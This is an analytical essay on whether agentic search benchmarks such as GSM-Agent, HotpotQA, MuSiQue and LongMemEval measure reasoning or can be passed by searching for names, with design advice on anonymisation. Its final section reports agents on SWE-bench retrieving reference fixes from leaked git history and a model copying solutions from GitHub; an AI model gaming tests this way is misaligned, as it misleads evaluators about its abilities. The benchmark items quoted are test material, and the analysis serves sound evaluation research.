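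Fewer namesakes could explain part of this improvement. In the earlier example, a quarter of the collection would have about 60 documents about an Alice, few enough for a single query returning 100 results to retrieve them all. But a smaller collection also has fewer receipts, price labels and diaries from other problems, so searches on content get easier too. The comparison cannot show which kind of search benefited.

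#### Different embedding models

By default, GSM-Agent's search tool uses OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large. Zhu and colleagues tried two alternatives and concluded that the choice had "only marginal impact" and left the order of the models unchanged. Their own figures don't support this:

| Model | text-embedding-3-large | text-embedding-3-small | all-MiniLM-L6-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 68% | 65% | 56% |
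| Grok-4 | 53% | 47% | 41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38% | 38% | 23% |
| Kimi K2 | 37% | 38% | 39% |
| GPT-4o | 23% | 25% | 20% |

Most changes between the two OpenAI embedding models were marginal, but switching to MiniLM, a much smaller model, lowered o3's score by 12 percentage points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 15. o3's search-complete rate also fell from 53% to 39%, even though its tool calls per problem rose from 13 to 20. The order of the models changed as well, with Kimi K2 going from almost level with Gemini 2.5 Pro to well ahead of it. A GSM-Agent score therefore depends partly on the search tool, and scores obtained with different embedding models are not comparable.

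In Manchanda and Shivaswamy's tests, names also swayed MiniLM the most of the three models. That sensitivity might have helped if agents on GSM-Agent got most of their evidence by searching for names, but scores mostly fell. This is only weak evidence against heavy reliance on names, because MiniLM may be worse at representing everything else and the names were missing from part of the collection.

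### The search for Kelly and Becky's apples

Zhu and colleagues published all 36 steps of o3's attempt at the question "How much more did Kelly pay than Becky in May 1990?" The table lists the steps that found new evidence and a few that did not.

| Step | Query | Needed documents found |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Kelly Becky May 1990 pay ledger | None |
| 5 | Becky May 1990 pay | Becky's discount record |
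| 9 | Kelly Becky electricity May 1990 bill | None |
| 16 | Kelly Becky May 1990 membership dues paid | None |
| 20 | Becky Kelly May 1990 | None |
| 31 | Kelly coupon May 1990 | Kelly's discount authorisation and order slip |
| 34 | Golden Delicious Apples 20 count price May 15 1990 Green's Local Grocery | Both price labels |
| 35 | Becky Thompson apples May 15 1990 Green's Local Grocery receipt | Becky's purchase log |

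The agent found one of the six documents within five steps and nothing new in the next 25. Nearly all its queries in those 25 steps combined one or two names with the date and a word for payment. Some added a guess about what the payment was for, such as electricity, lunch, a field trip or a phone bill.

The breakthrough came when the agent reasoned that Kelly might have a discount record, since Becky had one. A search for "Kelly discount record May 1990" failed, but replacing "discount record" with "coupon" brought up two of Kelly's documents. One was an order slip for apples, which gave the agent apple varieties, an exact date and a shop to search for. At step 34, it found both price labels with a query that named neither woman.

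This looks like the reasoning that GSM-Agent is meant to test. The agent inferred from what it had found what else must exist, and this worked after searches on names and dates had stalled. Names still helped, since three of the four successful queries contained one, but they worked only with a good guess about the content or, at step 5, a lucky choice of words.

A thorough name search, with one query per name and up to 100 results for each, might have solved the problem, but the agent didn't try it. It never searched for "Kelly" or "Becky" alone, and it asked for a further page of results only once in 36 steps.

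The cause of the stall is also uncertain. Zhu and colleagues do not say which of the six documents they had anonymised. At a rate of 30%, about two of the six would have been anonymised on average, and none would have been in roughly one in eight such problems. Even without anonymisation, a price label might not mention the customer, and the collection may have had enough other Kellys to push this one down the results. The document identifiers, such as "kellys_apple_price_label", contain the names, but the search tool ignores them.

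Zhu and colleagues interpret the trace differently. They assigned each query to the closest of 250 document clusters and found that more accurate models more often returned to a cluster they had left. The searches at steps 5 and 31 were such returns, but so were many of the failed searches between them, and the last three documents were in clusters new to the agent. A model that makes only one or two searches also has little chance to return to a cluster, so part of the correlation may simply reflect that more accurate models keep searching for longer.

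### Evidence that the name does not reach

Name search can miss documents even when nobody has tried to hide them. Natalia might appear as "Nat" in a chat, "Ms Petrova" on an invoice and "N.P." on a parcel label. Lexical search for "Natalia" misses all three. Dense retrieval may connect the nickname to the full name, but it can't link a particular "N.P." to Natalia unless the text contains other clues. The agent has to learn each alias from one document before it can use that alias to find another.

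Pronouns cause a similar problem, as in Natalia's diary entry about May, and so does splitting ordinary documents into passages for searching. Banerjee and colleagues asked questions that identified a research paper by its first author's surname or a few words of its title, but a paragraph from the middle of a paper usually contains neither. All five leading models they tested did better with 11 whole papers in the prompt than with the three paragraphs that a search had ranked highest. When the researchers put the titles and headings back around those paragraphs, four of the five models improved, although the test had only 38 answerable questions.

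In other problems, as with Hamilton Farm in GSM-∞, the question does not contain the name the agent needs. One example from Banerjee and colleagues asks which smart wearable came from a company based in Mumbai. The agent has to find the company, Himalaya Inc., before it can search for the product, FitBand. *GrepSeek* (Salemi, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) trains agents to follow such links one search at a time.

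Finally, a fact may not be about anyone in particular, like a price in a shop or a departure time in a bus timetable. If Kelly and Becky had bought their apples at the same shop's listed price, the price list would probably not name either of them, and an agent could find it only by working out that it needed the price of apples.

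## What a score shows when searching is enough

The case against a benchmark that name search can solve has three steps:

1. The benchmark's makers claim that a high score shows a certain ability, such as working out which facts are missing and finding them.
2. An agent without that ability could also score well by collecting every document that contains the protagonist's name.
3. A high score therefore can't establish the ability, because agents with and without it could both achieve one.

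High scores are therefore weak evidence that models can reason, though the models may still be able to. How weak depends on how well the shortcut works compared with solving the problem as intended. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021) compare the two using a simple formula in *MuSiQue*. Suppose a model gets each step of a problem right independently with probability p. It then solves a k-step problem with probability pᵏ. If it can instead skip to the last step and succeed with probability r, extra steps don't lower its chances.

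*Example: a model gets each step right 80% of the time, and a shortcut works 50% of the time. On two-step problems, reasoning succeeds 64% of the time and beats the shortcut. On four-step problems, it succeeds only 41% of the time and loses.*

Adding premises to make a benchmark harder can make name search a more attractive shortcut. One search for a rare name can return four documents as easily as two, while an agent that works out each missing fact has four chances to make a mistake instead of two.

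### Whether a shortcut exists and whether models use it

A tester can check for a shortcut by building a system that cannot do the intended reasoning and seeing whether it scores well. For name search, this could be a program that searches for the protagonist's name and passes everything it finds to a model to do the arithmetic. Zhu and colleagues treat name search as a risk to GSM-Agent but do not report such a test.

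A high score from a program that only searches for names would not show that ordinary models do the same. A model might reason its way to the evidence even when a name search would find it. To find out, a tester has to examine what the model does, or change the test to block the shortcut and see whether the score falls. Removing names is one way to block it, though the comparison needs careful controls.

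Research on multi-hop questions shows the difference between evidence that a shortcut can work and evidence that models use it. Between 2019 and 2021, researchers first showed that models could get high scores without combining facts, then estimated how much existing models depended on this shortcut, and finally built questions that made it harder to use.

### Multi-hop questions that needed only one paragraph

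Much of this research used HotpotQA, a 2018 collection of about 113,000 questions based on Wikipedia. In its standard version, each question comes with two paragraphs that are supposed to be necessary and eight distractors that share words with the question.

*Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (Min, Wallace and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that could not combine information from different paragraphs. It used BERT, a 2018 language model, to read each paragraph separately, propose an answer and estimate how likely the paragraph was to contain one. It then returned the answer from the paragraph with the highest estimate. The system scored 67.08 on F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that gives partial credit for answers that share words with the correct one. The best system on the public leaderboard scored 69.76, on a different set of questions.

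One question asks for the former name of the animal that a nature reserve was set up to protect. A reader is meant to learn from one paragraph that the reserve protects bonobos, and from another that bonobos were once called pygmy chimpanzees. But only one of the ten paragraphs describes an animal, so a reader can find the answer without knowing anything about the reserve.

Min and colleagues also tested people on 200 questions like this one, in which an unnamed person or thing connects the two paragraphs. Graduate students who saw all ten paragraphs scored 87.37. A different group, who saw the paragraph with the answer but not the other necessary one, still scored 82.06. The researchers then sorted 100 questions by hand to find out why:

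| What the question needed | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| Both paragraphs | 27% |
| One paragraph, because the distractors offered no plausible alternative | 35% |
| One paragraph, because part of the question was enough to find the answer | 26% |
| One paragraph, because the question asked for only one fact | 8% |
| Unclear, because the recorded answer was wrong or ambiguous | 4% |

In some of the 26%, a model could find the answer mainly from a name. One question asks who founded Kaiser Ventures and adds that the founder was an American industrialist known as the father of modern American shipbuilding. The company had only one founder, so a model can answer from the company's name and ignore the description.

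The single-paragraph system did much worse on questions that compared two things, such as which of two writers was born first. On the comparisons that needed both paragraphs, it scored 54.46, close to chance. HotpotQA therefore contained questions that required combining facts, but the overall score mixed them with many that did not.

Min and colleagues then replaced the distractors with the wrong paragraphs that their own system was most likely to choose. The system's score fell from 67.08 to 46.84. When they retrained it with distractors of the new kind, its score rose to 60.10, although it still could not combine paragraphs. A drop in score right after a benchmark changes is therefore weak evidence that the shortcut is blocked, because models may just not have adapted to the change yet.

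Chen and Durrett (2019), in *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, reached a similar conclusion with a more restricted model, which scored each sentence separately and picked the one most likely to contain the answer. It chose a sentence containing the answer for 57.2% of HotpotQA questions, compared with 5.4% for random choice, and for 66.1% of questions in WikiHop, another multi-hop dataset. These figures somewhat overstate how well the model could answer the questions, because picking the right sentence is easier than giving the answer.

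One example shows how repeated words can replace a step of reasoning. The question asks in which city the Oberoi family's hotel company has its head office. A model is meant to find that the family runs the Oberoi Group, and then that the group's head office is in Delhi. But the sentence about Delhi contains "Oberoi", "hotel company" and "head office", so a model can match it to the question directly, even though the question names the family and not the company.

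### How much of a score comes from combining facts

These experiments showed that the shortcut existed. *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) estimated how much ordinary models gained from it, using a test that works on any model. "DiRe" stands for disconnected reasoning, which means handling each fact without using the others.

Suppose a question asks which country became independent in the year the Cold War began. One paragraph dates the start of the Cold War to 1947, and another says that India became independent in 1947. The tester runs the model twice, removing a different one of these paragraphs each time, and keeps the answer the model gives with more confidence. If that answer is "India", the model did not need to see the two facts together.

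Trivedi and colleagues applied this test to XLNet, a strong language model of the time, and attributed only 17.5 of its 71.9 points on HotpotQA to combining facts. A much older and simpler model got about as many points by combining facts, so most of XLNet's improvement over it came from disconnected reasoning. As a check, they tested a version of XLNet that could read only one paragraph at a time. Its score was almost the same whether or not paragraphs were missing, as expected if the method works.

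This is better evidence about what models do than a system built to cheat, but it is still indirect. A model may combine facts when it has both and guess when one is missing. It may also know from training that the Cold War began in 1947, and so need only the other fact from the text. Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge that their test would unfairly penalise such a model. This problem is probably greater for today's models, which know far more. It should not arise with invented facts about Natalia's clips.

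The test also covered finding evidence, which is closer to name search. Trivedi and colleagues trained XLNet to identify the needed paragraphs when only one of the two was present, then combined its choices from the two runs. It scored 91.2, so it could identify nearly all the evidence without using either paragraph to find the other. Similarly, an agent that searches for "Natalia" finds her April sales and her May sales because both documents contain her name, without using what it learns from one to find the other.

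Their remedy required models to judge whether they had enough information. For each question, the model received one version with all the evidence and others with some of it missing, and it got credit only if it distinguished the complete version from the incomplete ones. This lowered the score that XLNet could reach through disconnected reasoning from 59.8 to 40.7. The remedy suits benchmarks with scattered premises, because an agent that can't detect a missing fact has nothing to prompt a search for it.

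### Questions designed so that no step can be skipped

For MuSiQue, Trivedi and colleagues built new questions by combining simpler ones. For example, "Who was the first President of Namibia?" (Sam Nujoma) and "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" (Hifikepunye Pohamba) combine to make "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?"

To check whether the second step depended on the first, the researchers removed the connecting name, leaving a question like "Who succeeded ___?" They gave the question to trained models along with the paragraph containing the answer and nine distractors. If the models could still find the answer, the name was unnecessary and the researchers generally discarded the pair. They kept only 26.5% of these second questions.

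The table shows how the filters that discarded such pairs affected the F1 scores of two models, one that could read only a single paragraph and one that could read everything.

| | Single-paragraph model | Model that reads everything |
|---|---|---|
| Without the filters | 59.2 | 60.6 |
| With the filters | 32.0 | 42.3 |

With the filters, the gap between the two scores grew from 1.4 points to 10.3, so reading the other paragraphs, which had hardly helped before, now helped considerably. Both scores also fell, but that is weaker evidence because harder questions alone could explain it. The single-paragraph model still got many answers right, and a model of the same kind scored 64.8 on HotpotQA.

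MuSiQue is still in use. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), for example, describes tests on all 2,417 answerable questions in its development set.

Its method does not carry over directly to GSM-Agent. In MuSiQue, the question leaves out the connecting name, so the model has to discover that name before it can take the next step. A GSM-Agent question gives the protagonist's name at the start, and searching for that name can turn up all the evidence. The facts also don't have to form a chain, so an agent can find the price of Kelly's apples before or after her discount.

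But GSM-Agent could use a similar check on whether each document is necessary. Its solvability filter doesn't check whether a model could manage with fewer documents, as o3 sometimes did. *BRIEF* (2024), which describes a way to generate multi-hop questions with language models, warns that without validation, such questions can look complex but not require several sources.

### Agents that search instead of reading everything

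The models in these older experiments received a few paragraphs and had no search tool. Two studies from 2026 tested agents that search much longer material, and both found that agents can score well while reading only part of it.

#### LongMemEval

Sen and colleagues compared grep with dense retrieval on 116 questions from LongMemEval, a benchmark that tests memory of long conversations. Each question comes with 39 to 66 chat sessions, one or more of which contain the evidence. Some questions ask for a single preference or fact the user mentioned. Others ask how something changed over time or require facts from several sessions.

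Grep won every comparison when results went directly into the context window, but not every one when they went to files. Sen and colleagues suggest that grep did well because many answers depend on exact details, such as dates and counts, that a search for the right words can find.

Their second experiment, which varied the number of irrelevant sessions, further weakens the case for grep. With all the sessions included and search results again going directly into the context window, dense retrieval scored higher than grep in five of the nine pairings. Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code scored 94.0% with grep, compared with 76.7% in the first experiment, and Sen and colleagues do not explain the difference. The results are good evidence that models can score highly using simple word searches, but not that these searches are reliably better than dense retrieval.

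Scores were lower on questions whose evidence was spread across several sessions. In one set of grep runs, the five models correctly answered between 69.3% and 83.9% of these questions, but between 92.3% and 100% of those about something the assistant had said in a single session. These figures are imprecise because the 116 questions were divided among six categories, but they suggest that searching was less often enough when the agent had to gather several facts.

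None of this measures name search. The protagonist of a LongMemEval question is usually the user, who takes part in every session, so searching for the user's name would not distinguish the needed sessions from the others. An agent has to search for content instead. Sen and colleagues also note that their tables do not show what the agents searched for or which passages they found. The first batch of results in the Chronos harness came from a dense search, apparently even in the grep runs.

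#### LongBench v2, LOONG and AA-LCR

Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026), in *You don't need long context*, tested whether agents with small context windows could handle tasks with long inputs. They stored the documents as files and gave the agents grep and a tool that reads short passages. The agents could use at most 16,000 tokens of context at a time. When a conversation reached 12,000 tokens, the agent summarised what it needed to continue and restarted from that summary.

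Three of their benchmarks use realistic documents:

- **LongBench v2** has 503 multiple-choice questions about texts of 8,000 to about two million words, including books, conversations and computer code.
- **LOONG** has 1,600 questions in English or Chinese about sets of financial reports, legal cases or academic papers. Its makers designed the questions so that the evidence is spread over several documents.
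- **AA-LCR** has 100 questions about sets of documents that average about 100,000 tokens, and 63 of the questions concern company documents.

The table compares the agents with a baseline that, according to Belcak and colleagues, received the full input.

| Benchmark | Model | Baseline | Agent with 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongBench v2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 68.0% | 67.6% |
| LongBench v2 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 70.8% | 72.6% |
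| LOONG (average score) | Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.1% | 79.3% |
| LOONG (average score) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 79.3% | 82.7% |
| AA-LCR | Claude Opus 4.5 | 65.0% | 84.0% |
| AA-LCR | GPT-5.6 Sol | 82.0% | 83.0% |

The agents matched or beat the baseline in every row except the first, where the difference was tiny. However, some of the gain may come from the extra opportunity to reason rather than from searching. On LOONG, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote about 190 tokens per question as a baseline and about 4,200 as an agent, including its search commands. The LongBench v2 baseline is also puzzling because GPT-5.6 Sol took in only about 18,000 tokens of new input per question, which suggests that it was already reading selectively.

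A high score on AA-LCR does not show that a model has read 100,000 tokens. Artificial Analysis (2025), which made the benchmark, announced that it "requires models to read 100k tokens of input" and infer answers that no document states directly. But GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better when it searched the documents as an agent than when it had them all in its prompt, and it took in about 11,000 tokens of new input per question instead of 94,000. A high score may still show that the model can draw inferences from several documents, because the agent had to combine whatever its searches found.

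Belcak and colleagues encouraged their agents to look for names. The instructions for LongBench v2 describe grep as a way to find where a name, number or phrase appears, and tell the agent to "search for the entities/claims each option hinges on". In one LOONG problem, the agent had to work out which of three papers cited which. It searched two of them for "OpenMoE", the language model that the third describes. It found the name in one paper's list of references, and later read the first 1,000 characters of that paper to confirm its title. It did not need to read all 138,000 characters of the three papers.

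In the other two published examples, the agents searched for content. One looked up a word in a grammar book to translate a sentence, and the other searched reports for phrases such as "consumer infringements". Three examples are too few to show how common each kind of search was, and Belcak and colleagues did not compare results with and without names. To isolate the effect of name search, they would have needed to test the same agents on the same questions and documents, changing only whether the name led to the evidence.

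### Searching for names as competent work

The OpenMoE search raises a serious objection to treating name search as a shortcut. A citation is a mention of another paper, so searching for that paper's name is the right way to find the citation. Reading every page would take longer and probably lead to more mistakes.

The same is true of much ordinary work. A clerk who needs to know what Kelly paid in May 1990 would look under Kelly. Hospitals file records by patient, courts by case and banks by account holder so that people don't have to work out what kinds of document might exist. An agent that ignored the name and started by guessing about coupons and price labels would be worse at the job. On this view, a benchmark that removes names tests a skill that people rarely need, and a model could score badly on it but be excellent at real work.

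This objection is right about the behaviour, but whether a score is valid depends on what people use it to claim. If a company wants an assistant to look up customers' records, a test should keep the names, along with the nicknames, misspellings and namesakes found in real files. A high score would then be good evidence that the assistant can find the right records.

Other tasks require inferring what is missing. An auditor who suspects fraud can't search for the name of an account that nobody has mentioned. They have to reason that money that left one account must have arrived somewhere, and that a transfer record or invoice may show where. If a benchmark's makers claim to test this ability, searching for a single name must not turn up all the evidence, even if such a search would be sensible in other tasks.

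Zhu and colleagues define agentic reasoning broadly as the ability to combine tool use, especially search, with reasoning. An agent that searches for Kelly, rejects documents from the wrong month and calculates what she paid arguably does that. But when they explain why they anonymise documents, they contrast searching by name with "reasoning about what information is needed". Name search threatens claims about this narrower ability much more than claims about the broad one.

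Even with the names kept, GSM-Agent would not be a realistic test of finding records, because almost all the records that match both the name and the month are evidence. A real customer's file could contain years of irrelevant purchases, and a search on the customer's name would return them all. An agent's score on GSM-Agent could therefore overstate how well it would find records in practice.

### Low scores and poor search tools

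Removing names creates the opposite risk, that a score will understate an agent's ability to reason. The score may fall because the search tool can't find the information without names, even if the agent correctly identified what it needed.

Min and colleagues tested their single-paragraph system on all of Wikipedia, using a word-matching search to choose the paragraphs it read. Its score dropped from 67.08 to 38.40 with the ten highest-ranked paragraphs, and using 500 raised it only to 39.12. Adding the two needed paragraphs to those 500 raised the score to 53.12, so at least 14 points of the drop came from paragraphs that the search had missed. For the question about the nature reserve, the search missed the paragraph about bonobos because the question doesn't mention them.

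GSM-Agent's solvability filter makes hard arithmetic an unlikely cause of low scores. Yet all 12 models in the main comparison failed on the same 12% of the sampled problems when they had to search. Most of the difficulty lies in getting the documents, but the scores don't show whether agents failed to think of the right queries or the tool returned the wrong results.

Scores also don't show whether an agent could identify when it had enough information. On average, o3 made 4.9 more tool calls after finding the last document it needed, and GPT-5 made 2.2. The extra calls could mean that the models had not identified what the problem required. But they could also be a sensible check that no other document fits better, particularly when the documents are anonymised.

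An agent's queries can help separate the two causes. In the problem about Kelly and Becky, o3 was right to look for Kelly's discount record, but it found the document only after changing the wording to "coupon". If it had stopped after the first attempt, it would have scored the same as an agent that had never thought of a discount.

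## Rewriting documents and moving the name into metadata

Zhu and colleagues tried to prevent name search in GSM-Agent by removing the protagonist's name from 30% of the documents. After generating the documents and correcting those that revealed too much, they chose this 30% at random and had a language model rewrite each one without the name. They moved the name into the document's metadata, which the search tool ignores but the agent can read after retrieving the document.

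A search for "Natalia" should then miss some of the evidence, but an agent that finds a rewritten document another way can still tell that it is about her.

### How the model rewrites a document

The model receives the document's text and metadata, along with a list of names and sometimes a date to remove. It must keep all the facts, numbers and relationships and produce text that reads naturally. The model can replace a name with the first person ("I sold" for "Natalia sold"), a role ("the cashier") or a relationship ("my brother").

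The choice affects how much the new text still reveals. The first person suits chats and diaries, where the protagonist is the writer. In a shop's record of Kelly's discount, she would more naturally be "the customer", which could describe someone in thousands of other documents. A phrase like "my brother" keeps a little more information, because it shows how two people are related.

Dates become relative expressions, such as "last month" or "two weeks ago", or vaguer ones, such as "recently" or "last spring". Replacing dates matters for protagonists with namesakes, because their questions include a month and year. If Alice's name were removed from a document but "May 1990" remained, a query copied from the question would still match part of it. But Zhu and colleagues mention only names when they describe the rewriting step, so it is unclear how often they also removed dates.

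The new metadata gives the document's type, its original date and a key to the people in it, such as "Me: Natalia". It can also include a note on where the document came from. In the sample output, the key replaces the list of names that other documents have in their metadata. If a harness showed agents only that list, they would see nothing for the rewritten documents and could not tell whom those documents were about.

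### Natalia's April sales

The instructions to the model include a worked example, a chat dated 29 April 2025 in which Natalia's father asks about her sales and she replies that she sold 48 clips in April. The rewritten version labels her message "Me" instead of "Natalia" and changes the text to "I sold 48 clips this month!" The metadata keeps the date and adds "Me: Natalia" and "From Natalia's phone". "Dad" was also on the list of names to remove, but it stays because it is a role.

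Removing "April" matters more than removing the name, because the other premise compares May's sales with April's. After the rewriting, only the date in the metadata indicates April.

An agent that has already found the document about May could still solve the problem like this:

1. It learns from the May document that it needs the April figure.
2. It searches for clip sales, because neither "Natalia" nor "April" appears in the text it needs.
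3. It finds the chat and confirms from the metadata that "Me" is Natalia.
4. It combines "this month" with the date of 29 April and concludes that 48 is the April figure.
5. It adds 48 and 24 to get 72.

The first two steps are the kind of reasoning GSM-Agent is meant to test. The rewriting adds the fourth step, which is easy here because Natalia sent the message in the same month as the sales.

Zhu and colleagues' instructions for writing documents include two other versions of the chat, dated 20 March 2018 and 2 June 2025, in which Natalia looks back on her April sales. If "in April" became "two months ago" in the June chat, an agent could still work out the month. But in the March chat, the most recent April was in 2017, so a natural replacement would be "last spring", one of the phrases the instructions suggest. Spring includes May as well as April, so the agent could no longer tell which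 month the 48 clips were sold in.

The solvability filter runs after the rewriting, so it should remove some of the problems that the rewriting damages. But a model that sees only Natalia's two documents, one with the number 48 and the other with "half as many as in April", can guess that 48 is the April figure even if nothing confirms it, so a damaged problem may still pass the filter. It would be safer to remove dates that show when a document was written and keep those that are part of a premise.

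### Finding a document and confirming whose it is

A name in the text of a document helps an agent find the document, because a query can match the name, and also lets the agent confirm that the document is about the right person.

Moving the name to metadata stops an agent from finding the rewritten chat by searching for "Natalia". If the agent retrieves the chat with a query about clips, it can still check the name and date. Without that check, it could only guess that the seller was Natalia.

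In principle, an agent could use the names in the metadata to find documents as well as confirm them, though slowly. It could run broad queries such as "receipt" or "diary", page through the results and keep every document with Natalia's name. GSM-Agent's limits make this impractical. Zhu and colleagues allow at most 50 tool calls per problem, each returning up to five documents, so an agent can see at most 250 of the 32,315 documents, or less than 1%. In the smallest version of the benchmark, which has about 2,000 documents, it can see about 12%.

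A different harness could remove this protection. If an agent could write a program to read every document and its metadata, the program could collect all the evidence by selecting the documents with the right name and month. The agent would not need to reason about what was missing.

Including the name in a query may also make the results worse once some documents no longer contain it. Most embedding models that Manchanda and Shivaswamy tested gave a shared name more weight than a shared meaning. A search for "Natalia clips April" might therefore rank documents about other Natalias above the rewritten chat. An agent that knows what it is looking for may get better results by leaving the name out, as o3 did when it found both price labels with a query about apples. Zhu and colleagues did not measure this effect.

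### How many problems the 30% rule reaches

Because Zhu and colleagues chose documents at random and not problem by problem, some problems have no rewritten documents at all. If each document has an independent 30% chance of selection, it has a 70% chance of escaping, and the chance that all k documents in a problem escape is:

0.7ᵏ

By the same reasoning, they would have had to rewrite about 53% of documents for 95% of four-document problems to include at least one rewritten document. If r is the share rewritten, the chance that none of a problem's four documents is rewritten is (1 − r)⁴, which equals 0.05 when r is about 0.53.

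| Documents in the problem | No document rewritten | Every document rewritten | Share to rewrite to reach 95% of such problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 30% | 95% |
| 2 | 49% | 9% | 78% |
| 4 | 24% | 0.8% | 53% |
| 6 | 12% | 0.07% | 39% |

GSM-Agent's problems have 4.41 documents on average, with a standard deviation of 1.74. Given that spread, about a quarter of the problems, or roughly 1,800, should have no rewritten documents. The true share may be a little higher, because the solvability filter could have removed problems with rewritten documents at a higher rate than the others. In problems without rewritten documents, name search works as well as it would without anonymisation.

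Name search alone could find all the evidence for at most about a quarter of the benchmark's problems, but o3 found all of it for 53%. In at least about 28% of problems, o3 must therefore have found at least one document whose text did not contain the name, which is good evidence that it was not relying on names alone. GPT-4o and Kimi K2 found all the evidence for only 22% and 24% of problems. Name search could explain those rates, although they do not show that either model searched that way.

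Random selection is also inefficient. It leaves a quarter of four-document problems untouched but rewrites three or all four documents in about 8% of them. Zhu and colleagues could have covered all 7,323 problems by rewriting one document in each, or about 23% of the documents.

Removing names from some of a problem's documents does not always block the shortcut, though. If one of four documents loses its entity name, name search can still find the other three, and an agent may be able to guess or infer the missing fact, as o3 may have done on some problems.

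### Why some names should stay

Zhu and colleagues don't explain why they chose 30% and report no tests of other rates. But a good argument against rewriting everything is that the agent needs somewhere to start.

If Kelly's and Becky's names and the month were missing from the text of all six of their documents, the agent could only guess at what the two women bought, and we would learn little about its ability to reason from its failure. If some of the names remain, it can find one document by name and use the contents to work out what other documents must exist. This is roughly how o3 got from Kelly's order slip to the price labels.

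Whether this works depends on which documents lose the name. *Example: suppose both documents about Natalia's clips originally contain her name, and each has a 30% chance of being rewritten.*

| Documents rewritten | Chance | What a search for "Natalia" finds | Clue to the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 49% | Both documents | None needed |
| April only | 21% | She sold half as many in May as in April | The mention of April |
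| May only | 21% | She sold 48 clips in April | None |
| Both | 9% | Neither document | "Clips" in the question |

If the name is removed only from the April document, the problem works as intended. The agent finds the comparison and then searches for the April figure it needs.

If the name is removed from only the May document, the agent finds an answer that looks complete. The question is how many clips Natalia sold altogether, and a sale of 48 is recorded in the document that still has her name. Nothing suggests that she sold any in May, so an agent could reasonably answer 48 and stop. To do better, it would have to check for other sales without any sign that they exist, which is a useful habit but different from working out which fact is missing.

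A benchmark maker could avoid this by removing the name from a document only when another document, still findable by name, shows that the first is needed. In this example, they would always rewrite the April document and never the May one.

When a problem has only one document and the name is removed from it, the agent has no clues from other documents and can search only with the other words in the question. If those words are as general as "How much did she pay?", success depends more on luck than on reasoning.

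### Names left in identifiers

The rewriting model produces new text and metadata but no new identifier. In the document-writing instructions, the chat about Natalia's April sales has the identifier "natalia_april_sales_chat". If the chat keeps that identifier after rewriting, the identifier reveals her name, the month and the topic, which is more than the rewritten text reveals.

Document identifiers often contain a person's name, as in "kellys_apple_price_label" from the problem about Kelly and Becky. Zhu and colleagues list six sample identifiers from other problems, and five contain a name, including "laura_flour_purchase_receipt" and "james_touchdown_stats".

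GSM-Agent's search tool ignores document identifiers. But if the benchmark were moved to a harness that stores each document as a file named after its identifier, an agent could list every file with "kelly" in its name and find Kelly's order slip, price label and discount authorisation with one command. Belcak and colleagues' agents worked with documents stored as files, using grep.

Searching the file names would be a better shortcut than searching the original text. It would find even a price label that never mentioned Kelly, and the results would not be limited to 100. The agent could also see from the file names what kinds of evidence existed before it opened anything. Other Kellys' files would appear in the list, but the agent could use the dates to rule them out. Storing the metadata at the top of each file would cause the same problem, because grep would search that too.

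The solution is to give documents meaningless identifiers, such as random numbers. Consecutive numbers would be risky because documents from the same problem could end up next to each other, and an agent that found one could find the others by opening its neighbours. Titles and email subject lines need the same treatment if the agent's tools can search them.

### Dates, details and pronouns

Dates can also connect the documents in a problem. Zhu and colleagues tell the model to give the documents the same date or dates within a few days of each other, so an exact date can narrow a search even without the name.

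The same is true of distinctive details. The model plans one story for each problem before it writes the documents, so a shop or a surname may appear in several of them. An agent that has found one document can then search for that detail instead of the protagonist's name.

The search for Kelly and Becky's apples shows the limits of such clues. o3 tried a query that combined the exact date, the shop, "receipt" and Kelly's name, but it found nothing new. Its next query combined the date and shop with a description of what it was looking for, and found both price labels.

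Using a detail from one document to find another is much closer to real research than searching for a name in the question. But if every document mentioned the same shop, an agent that found one document could find the rest by searching for the shop, without thinking about which facts were missing. Benchmark makers should check for names and for any other details that all the documents in a problem share.

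Gendered pronouns reveal much less. Searching for "she" would not single out Natalia's chat among thousands of documents, though an agent could use the word to rule out documents about men. In GSM-Agent, a pronoun adds almost nothing because the metadata already identifies the person, but it would matter more if the metadata were hidden.

### Future commits in SWE-bench

Information outside the main text has already compromised a well-known benchmark, SWE-bench. It gives an agent a real software project and a description of a problem to fix, then grades the result with the tests that accompanied the original fix. The project's files are as they were before that fix, but the project also has a history in git, a program that records each saved change as a commit.

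In 2025, a report posted on GitHub, a code-sharing site, described loopholes in the state of these projects. The history included commits made after the point at which the agent was supposed to start, and some of them contained the fix. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) cites this report and notes that the same leak later appeared in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor.

*Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) describes how agents could exploit the leak in a multilingual version of the benchmark. The setup software had removed future commits from Python projects. For projects in other languages, it had removed only the link to the online copy, leaving the full history on the agent's machine. Agents could take the number of a proposed change from the task description, look it up in the history and retrieve the reference fix. This is much like name search, because an identifier in the question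 leads directly to what the agent needs.

To measure the effect, *Claw-SWE-Bench* ran eight models in the same harness on 300 tasks, with and without the future commits. Without them, Claude Opus 4.7 fell by 8.0 percentage points, Kimi 2.6 by 5.0 and Qwen 3.6-flash by 2.0. The paper reports only one run per configuration, so the smaller drops could be due to chance. But 8 points is 24 tasks, and the fact that none of the eight models scored higher without the commits is good evidence that the leak had raised scores.

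Cleaning the history did not remove all access to the answers. While revising SWE-Bench Pro, Dan and colleagues found that a leading model had copied reference solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it still solved 237 of them. About a third of the successes therefore seem to have depended on access to the site, but the model could apparently solve the rest without it, even though it had copied those solutions too.

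Looking at the answers alone is a weak way to detect such copying. The SWE-bench maintainers (2025) checked how often fixes submitted for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks, contained the exact reference fix, ignoring comments. The average was 6.7%, and no submission exceeded 13% except one with a faulty file. These rates make wholesale copying unlikely, but a short fix can match by coincidence, and an agent can reword a fix it has copied. This check would be useless for GSM-Agent, where every correct agent gives the same number, so a tester would have to examine the searches.

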